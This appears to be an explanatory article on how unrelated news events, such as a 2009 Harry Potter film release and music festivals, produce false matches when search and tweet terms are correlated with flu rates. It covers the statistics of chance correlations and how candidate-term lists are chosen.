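# Coincident News Events as False Matches When Search and Social-Media Terms Are Correlated with a Target

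## How terms are matched to a target, and how a film came to look like flu

Governments, companies and researchers often need to know the current value of a quantity before official figures appear. They can estimate it by counting what people type into search engines or write on social media. An analyst compares past values of the quantity (the target) with the past frequencies of many words, phrases or search queries (the candidate terms). The analyst then puts the terms that rose and fell with the target into a model that uses their current counts to estimate the target's current value.

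When thousands or millions of candidate terms are compared with a target, some will correlate highly with it only because an unrelated event happened when the target peaked. Such a correlation is a coincident-event match. In England and Wales in July 2009, words from a Harry Potter film tracked the swine flu epidemic more closely than all but a handful of words about illness. Lampos (2012) reported the case in a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol and called it the "Harry Potter effect".

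### Why researchers count searches and posts

Flu is the most studied target, but the official figures for it are estimates that miss many of the sick. The disease is too common, and usually too mild, for a health service to register every case. Health authorities rely heavily on a sample of doctors, who report each week how many patients they saw with influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning flu-like symptoms as recorded by a doctor. The British figure in 2009 was the number of consultations per 100,000 people that ended in a diagnosis of ILI. Hansen (2017), in *Web data mining for public health purposes*, puts the sample in European countries at 1–5% of doctors, and cites a US study of the 2010–11 season in which only 45% of adults with ILI sought care.

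Official health data also arrive late. Hansen gives a typical delay of about a week. Britain's Health Protection Agency published its flu rates one to two weeks behind events, according to Lampos and Cristianini's 2010 study *Tracking the flu pandemic by monitoring the Social Web*, on which the thesis built. Some health statistics take far longer. Germany assesses vaccination coverage when children start school, so those figures are about five years behind. Researchers can get tweets within hours. Using such data to estimate a target's present value before the official figure comes out is called nowcasting, a term economists and weather forecasters already used. In Lampos's definition, the "present" can extend slightly into the recent past or the near future.

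Early studies chose their terms by hand. Hansen describes one by Gunther Eysenbach, who had no access to search records and so bought a Google advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms" during the 2004–05 season. The number of clicks on the advertisement correlated highly with the following week's flu cases. Polgreen and colleagues had search records from Yahoo and kept every query containing "flu" or "influenza". They had to remove queries with words such as "bird" and "avian", because interest in avian flu would have distorted the counts. Someone choosing terms by hand has to think of every such exception, as well as every useful word.

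Ginsberg and colleagues at Google avoided this labour in 2009 by selecting terms automatically. They scored the 50 million most frequent Google queries by how well each one followed past ILI figures and kept the best, which became the basis of the Google Flu Trends service. This method requires no knowledge of flu, but because nobody checks beforehand whether a term makes sense, it can select terms about a film or a festival.

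### From a count to a share

Raw counts are a poor basis for comparison because the total number of searches or posts also changes. Lampos and Cristianini collected an average of 160,000 tweets a day in the second half of 2009. As Twitter grew, the same system later collected more than a million a day. Suppose that 80 of 160,000 tweets contain the word "fever" on one day, and 400 of 1,000,000 contain it on a later day. The count has grown fivefold, which could be mistaken for an epidemic, but the share of tweets containing the word has fallen from 0.05% to 0.04%.

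Researchers therefore divide a term's count by the total volume. In the Twitter work, a term's value for a given day is the number of tweets containing it divided by all tweets collected that day. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* explains that Google Trends, the public tool that many later studies use, likewise reports searches for a term relative to all searches in the chosen period, on a scale from 0 to 100. A term's share can fall on a day when just as many people use it, because a football final or an election has raised the total.

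### What a correlation coefficient measures

With both series in hand, the analyst needs a number for how closely they move together. The usual choice is the linear correlation coefficient, r. For each time point, take the term's distance from its own average and the target's distance from its own average, and multiply the two. Add up these products, then divide by a quantity that removes the units:

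r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the term's share, y is the target, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

An invented five-week example shows how the calculation works. The flu column gives ILI consultations per 100,000 people, and the other columns give the number of tweets per 10,000 that contain each term.

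| Week | Flu rate | "fever" | Film title | "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 90 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 40 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| r with flu rate | | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The flu rate's distances from its average are −20, 0, 50, 0 and −30, and the film title's are −3, −2, 9, −1 and −3. The products are 60, 0, 450, 0 and 90, which add up to 600. The divisor is √(3,800 × 104), or about 629, so r is 0.95.

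Three quarters of that sum comes from week 3. The film's correlation is high because people tweeted about it a lot in the one week when flu was high and little in the weeks when flu was low. Its tweet counts did not have to follow the epidemic any more closely than that. The size of the counts does not matter either, since r would be the same if ten times as many people had tweeted about the film every week. The meaning of a word is not part of the formula, so a correlation of 0.95 for a film and one of 0.99 for a symptom look like the same sort of evidence.

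### The swine flu summer of 2009

The real case worked the same way on a much larger scale. Lampos and Cristianini gathered tweets posted within 10 kilometres of the centres of 54 British towns and cities over 24 weeks, from 22 June to 6 December 2009. Their target was the weekly ILI rate, which had an early, high peak in July, when the new H1N1 virus (swine flu) was spreading through the country.

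They began with 41 hand-picked words and phrases, such as "fever", "sore throat" and "headache", whose combined frequency had a correlation of 0.8556 with the flu rate for England and Wales. For the thesis, Lampos did not restrict the terms by subject. He took every word in the tweets from England and Wales, removed very common ones such as "the" and "about", and used a standard algorithm to reduce the rest to stems, so that "research", "researcher" and "researching" count as one term. (The algorithm cuts words by rule, which is why the results contain odd forms such as "harri" and "latitud".) He kept the 47,193 stems that occurred more than 50 times and correlated each with the flu rate.

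The official flu rate was weekly and the tweets were daily, so Lampos gave all seven days of a week that week's rate. He then smoothed both series with a moving average, replacing each day's value with the mean of the seven days centred on it. The smoothed flu rate peaked on 16 July.

That date is less exact than it looks. Thursday 16 July 2009 was the middle of the peak week and the only day whose seven-day average covers exactly that week, so the curve had to peak there regardless of which day the most people fell ill. Smoothing also spreads a short burst of tweets over several days, which makes it look more like an epidemic. It raised the correlations considerably even for sensible words. The hand-picked terms had an average correlation of 0.69 with the flu rates of five regions before smoothing, 0.84 with a seven-day average and 0.89 with a fifteen-day one. Smoothing can also raise the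 correlations of words unrelated to illness.

The term with the highest correlation of all 47,193 was "latitud", at 0.9367. "Flu" came second at 0.9344. Lampos was puzzled by the winner at first, and so looked for events around 16 July that people might have discussed on Twitter. A Harry Potter film, *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, had opened in Britain on 15 July. Two music festivals began on 16 July: Latitude, in England, and Benicàssim, in Spain, which may have drawn many British visitors and which a large fire interrupted. Sorted by origin, the twenty best terms look like this:

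| Origin | Number of stems | Stems and their correlation with the flu rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter film | 13 | harri 0.9112, slytherin 0.9094, potter 0.8972, dumbledor 0.8870, hogwart 0.8852, gryffindor 0.8813, ravenclaw 0.8738, princ 0.8635, ginni 0.8620, weaslei 0.8581, hermion 0.8540, draco 0.8533, snape 0.8486 |
| Flu | 4 | flu 0.9344, swine 0.9212, quarantin 0.8822, swineflu 0.8633 |
| Music festivals | 2 | latitud 0.9367, benicassim 0.8966 |
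| Probably graduation ceremonies | 1 | graduat 0.8965 |

Sixteen of the twenty stems are unrelated to flu, and no cut-off would have separated them from the other four. A threshold low enough to include "quarantin" would also include eight unrelated stems, among them "slytherin" and "hogwart", from the Harry Potter stories. Seventeen single stems each scored higher than the 41 hand-picked illness terms combined, and thirteen of those seventeen came from the film, the festivals or graduation. An analyst who judged terms by correlation alone would have kept stems such as "weaslei", a Harry Potter surname, and discarded the list of symptoms.

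The thirteen film stems are also much weaker evidence than their number suggests. They rose together because of one release, so they amount to a single coincidence. Lampos reported every correlation in the table as statistically significant, so the usual significance test did not filter out these false matches.

A more elaborate method did not solve the problem. Lampos applied LASSO, a form of regression that keeps a small set of terms and sets the weights of the rest to zero, to the same data. He shuffled the days into random order and split them into five parts, then fitted the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until he had tested on every part. The estimates on the test days were excellent, but the terms with the largest weights were mostly unrelated to illness. "Flu", "swine" and "harri" made the top twenty in all five rounds, alongside "lotteri", "thunder"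 and, in one round, "bastil" (presumably Bastille Day, 14 July). Lampos concluded that the model had overfitted, capturing the peculiarities of those 24 weeks rather than a general relation between tweets and flu. The test was unlikely to reveal this because shuffling puts most test days next to training days from the same epidemic, when the same film was in cinemas.

### Short periods and single peaks

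Lampos claimed, generalizing from the case, that an unrelated event is more likely to correlate with the target when the data cover a short period, and more likely still when the target occurred only once in that period.

The second claim depends on the difference between occurrences and data points. An occurrence is one rise and fall of the target, such as an epidemic, and can span many data points. The Twitter study had 168 daily values, but a single July peak dominated them. To correlate well with that curve, a term had to be frequent in mid-July and rare in most other weeks. Terms for any event that people discussed in mid-July and then stopped discussing would meet this condition. If the data had included a second epidemic of similar size, say in the following winter, terms about the film and the festivals would not have risen with it, and their correlations would have dropped.

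For the same reason, Lampos's lecture slides, *Detecting Events and Patterns in the Social Web with Statistical Learning*, recommend as a remedy official data "with as many peaks/troughs as possible". Both claims are plausible, but they rest on one striking case. Lampos illustrated them with a sketch of hypothetical events and did not rerun the selection on longer and shorter periods to see how quickly false matches disappear.

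### Three kinds of false match

Coincidence with a news event is one of three ways a term can correlate with a target and still be a poor indicator of it. It helps to distinguish them because their remedies differ.

In a coincident-event match, an unrelated event happened when the target peaked. "Latitud" is the clearest example. The festival and graduation ceremonies both take place every summer, but their matches are not seasonal, because flu in Britain does not normally peak in July. The 2009 peak was an exception, and it coincided with the festival's usual date.

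A seasonal match occurs when a term and its target follow the same yearly calendar. American flu peaks in winter, and so does interest in school basketball, which is why "high school basketball" was among the 100 best-scoring queries in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, by Ginsberg and colleagues. Their final model left it out because it used only the top 45. The 81st query was "oscar nominations", and the model's performance fell steeply when they added it. A seasonal match can last through several years of data because the coincidence repeats every winter. It fails when the target departs from its usual timing, as flu did in 2009.

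News-driven searching is harder to recognise, because the term is relevant. A healthy person who searches for "swine flu symptoms" after watching a television report enters the same query as a patient. Hansen traces this concern to Eysenbach, who warned in 2006 of an "epidemic of fear", in which people search for a disease because they are worried about it, not because they have it. News coverage and illness can also rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Comparison of five influenza surveillance systems during the 2009 pandemic* reports that laboratory detections of flu virus in the Netherlands had a small peak around the start of August 2009 and a larger one in November, and that newspaper and television coverage peaked at the same times. A term that tracked only news coverage would therefore have correlated well with the virus that year.

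This casts some doubt even on the four flu stems in the British table. "Flu", "swine", "quarantin" and "swineflu" are all words that a newspaper would print, and none of them names a symptom. Some of the people who used them were no doubt ill, but the correlation doesn't show how many.

### Why the link has to last

A term can be useful for nowcasting without causing the target. Flu, for example, leads people to tweet about fever. Lampos also estimated rainfall from tweets, and there too the words were a consequence of what he wanted to measure. He assumed that an "identifiable – possibly causal – link" exists between events in the world and what people write online.

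A term can be useful even when neither it nor the target influences the other. For example, basketball searches and flu do not affect each other, but in an ordinary year a rise in basketball searches is a fair sign that flu season has begun. Hansen found that a method that discounted the expected seasonal pattern selected queries more relevant to flu, but those queries did not produce the best estimates, which also suggests that relevance and predictive value only partly overlap.

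Prediction requires that the link between term and target still hold when the model is in use. "Latitud" fails this test because the festival returns each July, and a model that had learned its weights in 2009 would raise its flu estimate whenever people tweeted about the line-up. The film stems would also raise the estimate at the next Harry Potter release. Hansen describes such terms as false positives, which may not stay correlated with the target.

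A genuine link between a term and flu can also stop holding. "Swine" and "swineflu" did refer to the 2009 epidemic, but people with ordinary winter flu in a later year would have little reason to use them. "Fever" and "sore throat" are more likely to remain useful, because people will probably keep having these symptoms and mentioning them whatever newspapers call the virus. That judgement comes from knowing about flu and how people talk when they are ill. It could not have come from the 168 days of data, in which "latitud" did better than any of these terms.

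## Why few occurrences make coincidences likely

The 168 daily values in the Twitter study provided far fewer than 168 chances to detect a bad match, because the flu rate hardly changes from one day to the next and had only one large peak. Two calculations show how much this matters. The first gives the number of unrelated terms that reach a high correlation by chance, and the second gives the number whose bursts happen to fall on the target's peaks. Both are illustrations with simplified assumptions, and neither comes from a published study.

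### Chance correlations and the number of observations

Suppose that none of the 47,193 word stems had anything to do with flu. Suppose also that the values of every stem and of the flu rate follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that each observation is independent of the others, so that a high value in one week gives no hint of the next week's. The chance that a stem reaches a given r then depends only on the number of observations, n. To find it, convert r into

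t = r × √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

and look up the chance of exceeding t in Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, a standard function in statistical software. With eight observations, r = 0.9 gives t = 5.06, and the chance of exceeding that is 0.00116. Multiplying by 47,193 gives about 55 false matches.

| Independent observations | Chance that one unrelated stem reaches 0.9 | Expected number among 47,193 | Correlation that about one stem would reach |
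|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | practically zero | less than 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.000000001 | 0.00005 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.0012 | 55 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 880 | 0.999 |

With 24 independent observations, an analyst would have to repeat the study about 20,000 times, using new unrelated words each time, to find one correlation of 0.9. With five observations, a single study would produce 880 of them. In the real data, three unrelated stems ("latitud", "harri" and "slytherin") had correlations above 0.9, which would be almost impossible if the study had contained even 24 independent observations of the kind assumed here.

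### Effective sample size

The usual way to count the information in such a series is its effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, trace the idea to the statistician M. S. Bartlett in 1935 and give the standard formula for a correlation between two series:

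ν = n / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖγₖ]

Here ν is the effective sample size and n is the number of data points. The target's correlation with itself k steps later is ρₖ, the term's is γₖ, and the sum runs over lags k from 1 to n − 1. If each series had a correlation with itself of 0.9 after one day, 0.81 after two, 0.73 after three and so on, 168 days of data would be equivalent to about 18 independent observations.

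Because the formula multiplies the two autocorrelations, a smooth target alone does not reduce the effective number of observations. If a word's daily counts were uncorrelated from day to day, the products would be zero and all 168 days would count. But after a seven-day moving average, neighbouring values share six of their seven days, and against a slowly changing target the formula gives about 168/7 = 24 observations. The study also has only 24 official weekly flu rates, so 24 is a generous figure for these data.

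*Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) explains that a significance test has to use ν in place of n. Medrano and colleagues give an approximation in which √(ν − 3) × arctanh(r) follows a standard normal distribution when the series are unrelated. For r = 0.9 and ν = 168, this gives 18.9, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. For ν = 5 it gives 2.1, which one unrelated term in 53 would exceed. An analyst who counts all 168 days will find even r = 0.16 statistically significant, which is very little evidence of a real relationship when the series is smoothed.

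Climate researchers face the same problem with longer records. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) calculates that 480 monthly values, covering 40 years, amount to about 50 effective observations with one pattern of autocorrelation and 25 with another. As the autocorrelation approaches 1, the whole series becomes essentially one observation.

### What a single epidemic is worth

An epidemic curve is smoother still. For smooth series, Medrano and colleagues replace the sum with a shortcut based on how fast the two series change:

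ν = n × √[(var ẋ + var ẏ) / 2π]

Here ẋ and ẏ are the changes per time step, after rescaling both series to a variance of 1. For two bell-shaped humps of the same width, this reduces to roughly n/(2.5s), where s is the standard deviation of the hump in days. A hump with s = 14 stays above half its height for about 33 days, and in a 168-day window it is equivalent to 4.8 observations. A hump with s = 8.4 stays above half its height for 20 days and is equivalent to 8.0. Subtracting each series' average first, as the strict version requires, raises these to 5.7 and 8.8. The bottom two rows of the table are therefore closer to the July 2009 situation than the top two.

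A single hump is such weak evidence because it has few features to match. Collecting the data more often does not help. Hourly counts would give 4,032 data points, but the hump would also span 24 times as many steps, so ν would stay the same.

These figures are rough because the shortcut applies to series that fluctuate in the same way throughout, unlike a quiet half-year with one epidemic. In simulations, Medrano and colleagues also found that the estimates were biased when the series was short relative to its smoothness. Still, experiments with random series confirm that length does little to prevent high correlations by chance. *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* (2023) reports that the highest correlation among a million pairs was 0.64 for series of 50 independent normal values, but 0.98 for 630-week random walks (series that add a random step each week).

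### The best match among many terms

An analyst who ranks terms looks first at the top of the list. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived how high a correlation chance alone can put there. They define the maximum spurious correlation as the highest correlation that any combination of s candidates, out of p, reaches with a target unrelated to all of them. For single candidates that are also unrelated to one another, n times the square of this maximum is typically close to

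2 ln p − ln(ln p)

With 47,193 candidate terms, the expression equals 19.1, so 168 independent observations would give a best chance match of about √(19.1/168) = 0.34. With 50 million terms, the best chance match would be 0.44. Cutting the observations from 168 to 24 has a larger effect than this thousandfold increase in terms, raising the best chance match among the original 47,193 to about 0.76.

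That last figure comes from the exact t distribution, because the approximation is already poor at 24 observations, where it gives 0.89. At eight it gives 1.55, which is impossible for a correlation. The theorem requires a large sample of independent observations with few extreme values. Successive points on a smooth epidemic curve are far from independent, and a word that almost nobody uses until a film opens produces very extreme values.

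Fan and colleagues offer a way to handle candidates that resemble one another. Their "multiplier bootstrap" keeps the candidates' actual values, gives every observation a random weight, and records the best match. Repeating this many times shows how good a match can arise by chance among those candidates. The method would account for thirteen film words rising together, but it still treats the observations as independent.

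They tried it on the activity of one gene in 90 people, with 47,292 other measurements of gene activity as candidates, almost the same number as in the Twitter study. LASSO selected 25 of them, and a model refitted to those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the target. The bootstrap showed that this was no better than chance. For a model with 23 candidates, the typical chance correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.91 in the real data. Only models with two or three candidates had correlations above the level that chance reaches one time in ten. Data on 90 unrelated people also provide far more evidence than data on one epidemic.

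Raising the correlation threshold slightly can matter a great deal, because false matches appear abruptly as the threshold falls. *Large Scale Correlation Screening* (Rajaratnam, 2011) calls this a phase transition and gives formulas for where it occurs. Under the t distribution, with 24 independent observations and 47,193 unrelated terms, the expected number of false matches is 0.06 at a threshold of 0.8, about 3 at 0.7 and about 46 at 0.6. With only eight observations, the expected number is already about 400 at 0.8.

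### More terms or more time

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) argue more broadly that any large enough database must contain regularities, whatever it records, and that most of them are spurious. Their proof uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which patterns must appear in any large enough structure.

Each of the 512 possible rows of nine zeros and ones contains three equal digits that are evenly spaced. A row of eight can avoid this, as 01100110 does. Van der Waerden's theorem extends the result to patterns of any length and any number of symbols, if the row is long enough, and Ramsey's theorem gives a similar guarantee for groups of related items. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. Nearly all long strings of digits are random in one mathematical sense, which is that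 they have no description much shorter than themselves. From this, Calude and Longo conclude that spurious correlations vastly outnumber the rest.

The theorems are sound, but they give little guidance on a case like the flu words. They guarantee patterns of equally spaced digits or uniform groups, not a high r between two series. The databases may also have to be enormous. The proven upper limit on the length needed for a pattern of k equal digits is 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^(k + 9))))). *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* objects that Calude and Longo do not show how much data it takes to produce a correlation of a given size. Most *possible* databases are random, but that does not mean most actual ones are, since people's searches and posts are not random digits.

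The warning that more data brings more spurious correlations applies when a database grows by adding terms, because each new term is another chance of a false match. Adding data from a longer period can have the opposite effect, because every further rise and fall of the target is a test that an unrelated term may fail.

### Counting peaks instead of data points

The second calculation measures that effect. It uses 5,000 terms, each close to zero except for k short bursts on random days in a 168-day window. The target has k peaks, more than a week apart and away from the ends of the window. A term counts as a match if each of its bursts falls within three days of a different peak.

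A single burst matches a single peak if it falls on any of seven days out of 168, so the chance of a match is 7/168, or 1 in 24. With k bursts and k peaks, there are k! ways to pair them (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), and each pairing has a chance of (7/168)ᵏ. The chance that every burst matches a peak is therefore k!(7/168)ᵏ.

| Peaks and bursts (k) | Chance of a match in 168 days | Expected matches among 5,000 terms | Expected matches if the window is 336 days |
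|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 24 | 208 | 104 |
| 2 | 1 in 288 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,304 | 2.2 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1 in 13,824 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The formula does not include the number of data points. Doubling the window halves the false matches from 208 to 104 if the target still has only one peak. If the longer window also contains a second peak, the false matches drop to 4.3. Both of Lampos's claims hold in this model, but the number of occurrences has a much larger effect than the length of the period.

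The calculation deliberately counts all peaks equally, which overstates the protection from smaller ones, because a correlation coefficient gives more weight to larger peaks. Suppose a target has two narrow peaks of the same shape, the second h times as high as the first, and a film title matches the first perfectly and misses the second. Its correlation with the target, r, is then about 1/√(1 + h²). If the peaks are equally high, r is 0.71 and the film title drops out of the ranking. If the second is half as high, r is still 0.89, and at a fifth of the height it is 0.98. Two epidemics of very different size may therefore offer little more protection against false matches than one.

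### Event coincidence analysis

Researchers who study floods, droughts and other discrete events have a formal method for this kind of counting. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) reduces each series to a list of dates and counts how often events in one list fall close to events in the other. *CoinCalc* (2016), which describes a software package for the method, notes that it ignores the size of the events.

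The method yields two rates that matter separately for search terms: the share of target peaks with a burst of the term nearby, and the share of the term's bursts with a target peak nearby. Searches for a football club's name might burst after each of 20 matches in 168 days. If the dates were random, the chance that at least one burst fell within three days of a single flu peak would be 1 − (1 − 7/168)²⁰, or 57%. If that happened, the first rate would be 1, but the second would be about 1 in 20. A film title with a single burst near the flu peak would have a rate of 1 on both.

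To judge whether a rate is higher than chance, Donges and colleagues assume that events fall independently and uniformly over the period. The number of coincidences then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Their formula requires many events, spaced much more widely than the tolerance, and they recommend simulation when these conditions fail. With three bursts and three peaks, for example, the formula gives a chance of 0.0017 that all three peaks have a burst nearby. This is about four times the exact chance of 0.00043, because a burst close to one peak cannot also be close to another.

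For a target with one peak, even the exact calculation does little to rule out coincidence. The probability that a single burst falls within three days of the peak by chance is 1/24, or 0.042, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. Requiring the burst to fall on the same day as the peak lowers the probability to 1/168, but about 30 of 5,000 terms would still match by chance.

Donges and colleagues applied the method to 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemic outbreaks worldwide between 1950 and 2009. About 20% of the outbreaks had followed a flood in the same country within a month, a higher share than in nearly all of 1,000 simulations with random dates. But they caution that floods and epidemics in the tropics both cluster in the rainy season, so unrelated events in successive rainy seasons could produce significant coincidences over longer intervals.

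### Matches that come in groups

The peak calculation also assumes random dates, and clustering of that kind breaks this assumption. Festivals, film releases and graduation ceremonies are concentrated in certain weeks. If twice as many terms as usual burst in the week when the target peaks, the expected number of matches with a single peak doubles, from 208 to 416.

Annual events make the problem worse because they fall at about the same time each year, so four winter peaks rule out barely more seasonal matches than one does. *Disentangling synchrony from serial dependency in paired event time series* (2019) found that clustered events distort event coincidence analysis much less than an earlier measure, event synchronization. But even with event coincidence analysis, four identical winters do not provide four independent tests.

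Terms also depend on one another, as the thirteen Harry Potter stems did. Suppose that all 5,000 terms came in groups of thirteen, with each group tied to a single event, giving about 385 independent events. With three target peaks, the expected number of matching terms would still be 2.2. A study's chance of at least one false match would fall from 89% with independent terms to 15%, but when one term in a group matched falsely, the other twelve would too.

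Under these assumptions, a single coincidence normally puts a group of related terms at the top of a ranking, so finding thirteen of them there does not confirm a real relationship with the target.

### The 1,152 points behind Google Flu Trends

Google's researchers fitted their final flu model to 1,152 data points. If these had been independent, the best unrelated query among 50 million candidates would have reached a correlation of only about 0.17, according to the formula of Fan and colleagues, which is too low for false matches to be a concern.

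The 1,152 points covered 128 weeks in each of nine American regions, drawn from four flu seasons, 2003–04 to 2006–07. If we assume, for illustration, that each season's hump had a standard deviation of four weeks, the shortcut for smooth series makes the 128 weeks equivalent to about 13 independent observations. About 700 of 50 million unrelated queries would then reach a correlation of 0.9 by chance in a single region. With 20 effective observations, only about two would. The total of 1,152 points is not enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

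The nine regions provide more independent observations than one region would, but far fewer than nine times as many. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a formula for observations spread over an area A, where correlation fades exponentially with distance. They are equivalent to about A/(2πξ²) independent observations, where ξ is the distance over which the correlation falls to about a third. The formula applies to totals, not correlations, so it is only a rough guide here. The United States without Alaska and Hawaii covers about 8 million square kilometres. It would count as about five independent places if ξ were 500 kilometres, and as little more than one if ξ were 1,000 kilometres.

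Google's researchers argued that a random query is much less likely to fit the flu figures in all nine regions than in one. This is true of local coincidences, because a festival in Oregon would not raise searches in Florida. It would also be true of national events if epidemics reached the regions at different times, since a query that rose everywhere at once would not fit every region. But American flu seasons overlap heavily from region to region, so a national film release or television broadcast that affects searches everywhere in the same week can produce a match in all nine.

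The four seasons gave better protection against one-off events, since searches for a film released in one winter would not have matched the other three. But they did almost nothing to rule out seasonal matches, such as the basketball and Oscar queries that scored well on Google's list.

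## Choosing which terms may be considered

Before calculating correlations, an analyst has to decide which terms to include. An open list includes every term in the data. Lampos used one with 47,193 stems, and Google used one with 50 million queries. A restricted list includes only terms with a plausible link to the target. Leaving "slytherin" off the list, for example, prevents it from matching the epidemic. But a person or program has to judge which links are plausible, and may exclude useful terms as well as film titles.

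### A list taken from pages about flu

Lampos drew his restricted list from two web pages rather than picking the words himself. One was Wikipedia's article on influenza. The other was a page about swine flu on the website of Britain's National Health Service, where people who thought they had the disease described their experiences. He took all the text, removed common words and reduced the rest to stems, which left 1,560 candidates. Most of these had nothing to do with illness, but pages about flu are unlikely to contain the names of Harry Potter characters.

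He then applied LASSO to these stems over the same 24 weeks of 2009. He fitted the model to one region's flu rate, used a second to decide how strictly to limit the stems, and tested it on the other three. The average correlation was 0.93. The best combination of regions gave 0.96 and kept 97 stems, headed by "lung", "unwel" and "temperatur". A few, such as "page" and "nation", looked accidental, but most concerned illness.

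The open list's estimates were as accurate on its own test days as the restricted list's were, so accuracy was no reason to prefer the restricted list. Every test of either list fell within the same 24 weeks, when a word about a film could track flu as well as a word about headaches. Lampos could tell such words apart only by reading them.

He also suspected that single words were part of the problem, because an unrelated word is more likely to match by chance than a longer piece of text. In later work he added pairs of words to the candidates.

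### How much a shorter list helps

Lampos gave a second reason for restricting the list, taken from statistical theory. LASSO gives each term a weight, and with limited data those weights will differ from the best possible ones. Under certain conditions, the size of this error grows roughly in proportion to

√(k log p / N)

Here k is the number of terms that receive a non-zero weight, p is the number of candidate terms, and N is the number of observations. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it is useful only for comparisons.

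In the Twitter study, k = 97 and N = 168. The natural logarithm of 47,193 is 10.76, which gives √(97 × 10.76 / 168) = 2.49. The logarithm of 1,560 is 7.35, which gives 2.06. Removing 97% of the candidates therefore lowers the expected error by only 17%. Keeping all 47,193 candidates and collecting 246 days of data instead of 168 would have the same effect, if the days were independent.

The 168 days were not independent. If they are equivalent to about eight independent observations, the error is 4.6 times as large as the formula gives for N = 168, and no realistic shortening of the list could make up for that. Lampos cites another bound that also grows only with the logarithm of p, but it requires that no candidates be nearly interchangeable, and the thirteen film stems would violate that condition.

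The restricted list helped mainly because its stems were chosen by subject, which changes the ratio of false matches to relevant ones. If Lampos had instead picked 1,560 of his 47,193 stems at random, the sixteen unrelated stems in the top twenty would have been reduced to about 0.5 on average, and the four flu stems to about 0.13. The list would have been shorter, but the ratio would have stayed at four to one.

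### The case for an open list

Google's researchers fitted 450 million models, one for each query in each region. They could have saved much of that computation by first removing queries unrelated to flu, but *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* gives two reasons for keeping them. Aggressive filtering might have eliminated valuable data, and if the highest-scoring queries had turned out to be entirely unrelated to flu, that would have shown that the selection method was invalid.

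The second reason is strong, and Lampos's own results support it. Sixteen of the top twenty stems were unrelated to the target, which showed that 24 weeks of data with one large peak were too little for choosing words by correlation. If he had started with the restricted list, he would have seen high correlations, sensible symptom words and no sign of trouble. But those words would have passed only the same weak test that "slytherin" passed. Filtering removes the most obvious false matches but does not improve the evidence for the remaining terms.

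The warning is less clear when only some of the top terms are unrelated. All of Google's best 45 queries were related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 were not, and those 19 made up 56% of that group's search volume. *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression* (Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues, 2019) also counts queries with only a weak link to flu, such as those about antibiotics, and concludes that a third of the top 100 were weakly related or unrelated. Google treated its list as a success, and there is no agreed proportion of unrelated terms at which an analyst should stop trusting the rest.

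An analyst can combine the two approaches by ranking the open list first, reading the top hundred or so terms to see how many are unrelated to the target, and then restricting the list before fitting a model. If most are unrelated, the data probably contain too few occurrences to support the relevant terms either.

### Automatic relevance filters

Fifty million queries are too many for people to read, so researchers have looked for ways to measure relevance by computer. Priedhorsky and colleagues used Wikipedia, whose articles belong to categories that belong to broader categories. They started with the article "Influenza" and the 572 articles it links to. For each one, they counted how many levels they had to climb from "Influenza" to reach a category the two articles shared. This distance is 1 for "Influenza" itself and 2 for "Infection", which shares the category "Infectious diseases"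 with "Influenza" at the second level. The largest distance was 7. The links alone would have been a poor filter, since "Influenza" also links to George W. Bush, who was president shortly before the 2009 pandemic.

Lampos, Zou and Cox (2017), in *Enhancing Feature Selection Using Word Embeddings*, measured relevance from the way people use words. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a program learns it from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They trained theirs on 215 million British tweets, because tweets resemble the informal language of searches, and then scored 35,572 Google queries:

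1. Average the embeddings of the words in a query, ignoring common words such as "the".
2. Describe the target with a few positive terms ("#flu", "fever", "flu", "flu medicine", "gp" and "hospital") and a few negative ones ("bieber", "ebola" and "wikipedia"). "Bieber" is there to exclude "Bieber fever", enthusiasm for the singer Justin Bieber.
3. Measure the query's similarity to each of these terms on a scale from 0 to 1.
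4. Divide the sum of the positive similarities by the sum of the negative ones.
5. Keep queries whose score is far enough above the average.

A query equally similar to all six positive and three negative terms would score 6/3 = 2. The actual average was 2.165, with a standard deviation of 0.191, so a cut-off one standard deviation above average is about 2.36. A query with a similarity of 0.8 to each positive term and 0.6 to each negative one would score 4.8/1.8 = 2.67 and pass.

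They tested the filter on weekly flu rates in England over three seasons, from 2012–13 to 2014–15. For each season, they trained an elastic net model, which is closely related to LASSO, on all the earlier data back to 2007.

| Terms admitted | Average number of queries | Mean error (consultations per 100,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35,572 | 4.44 |
| Similarity score at least 2.5 standard deviations above average | 303 | 3.01 |
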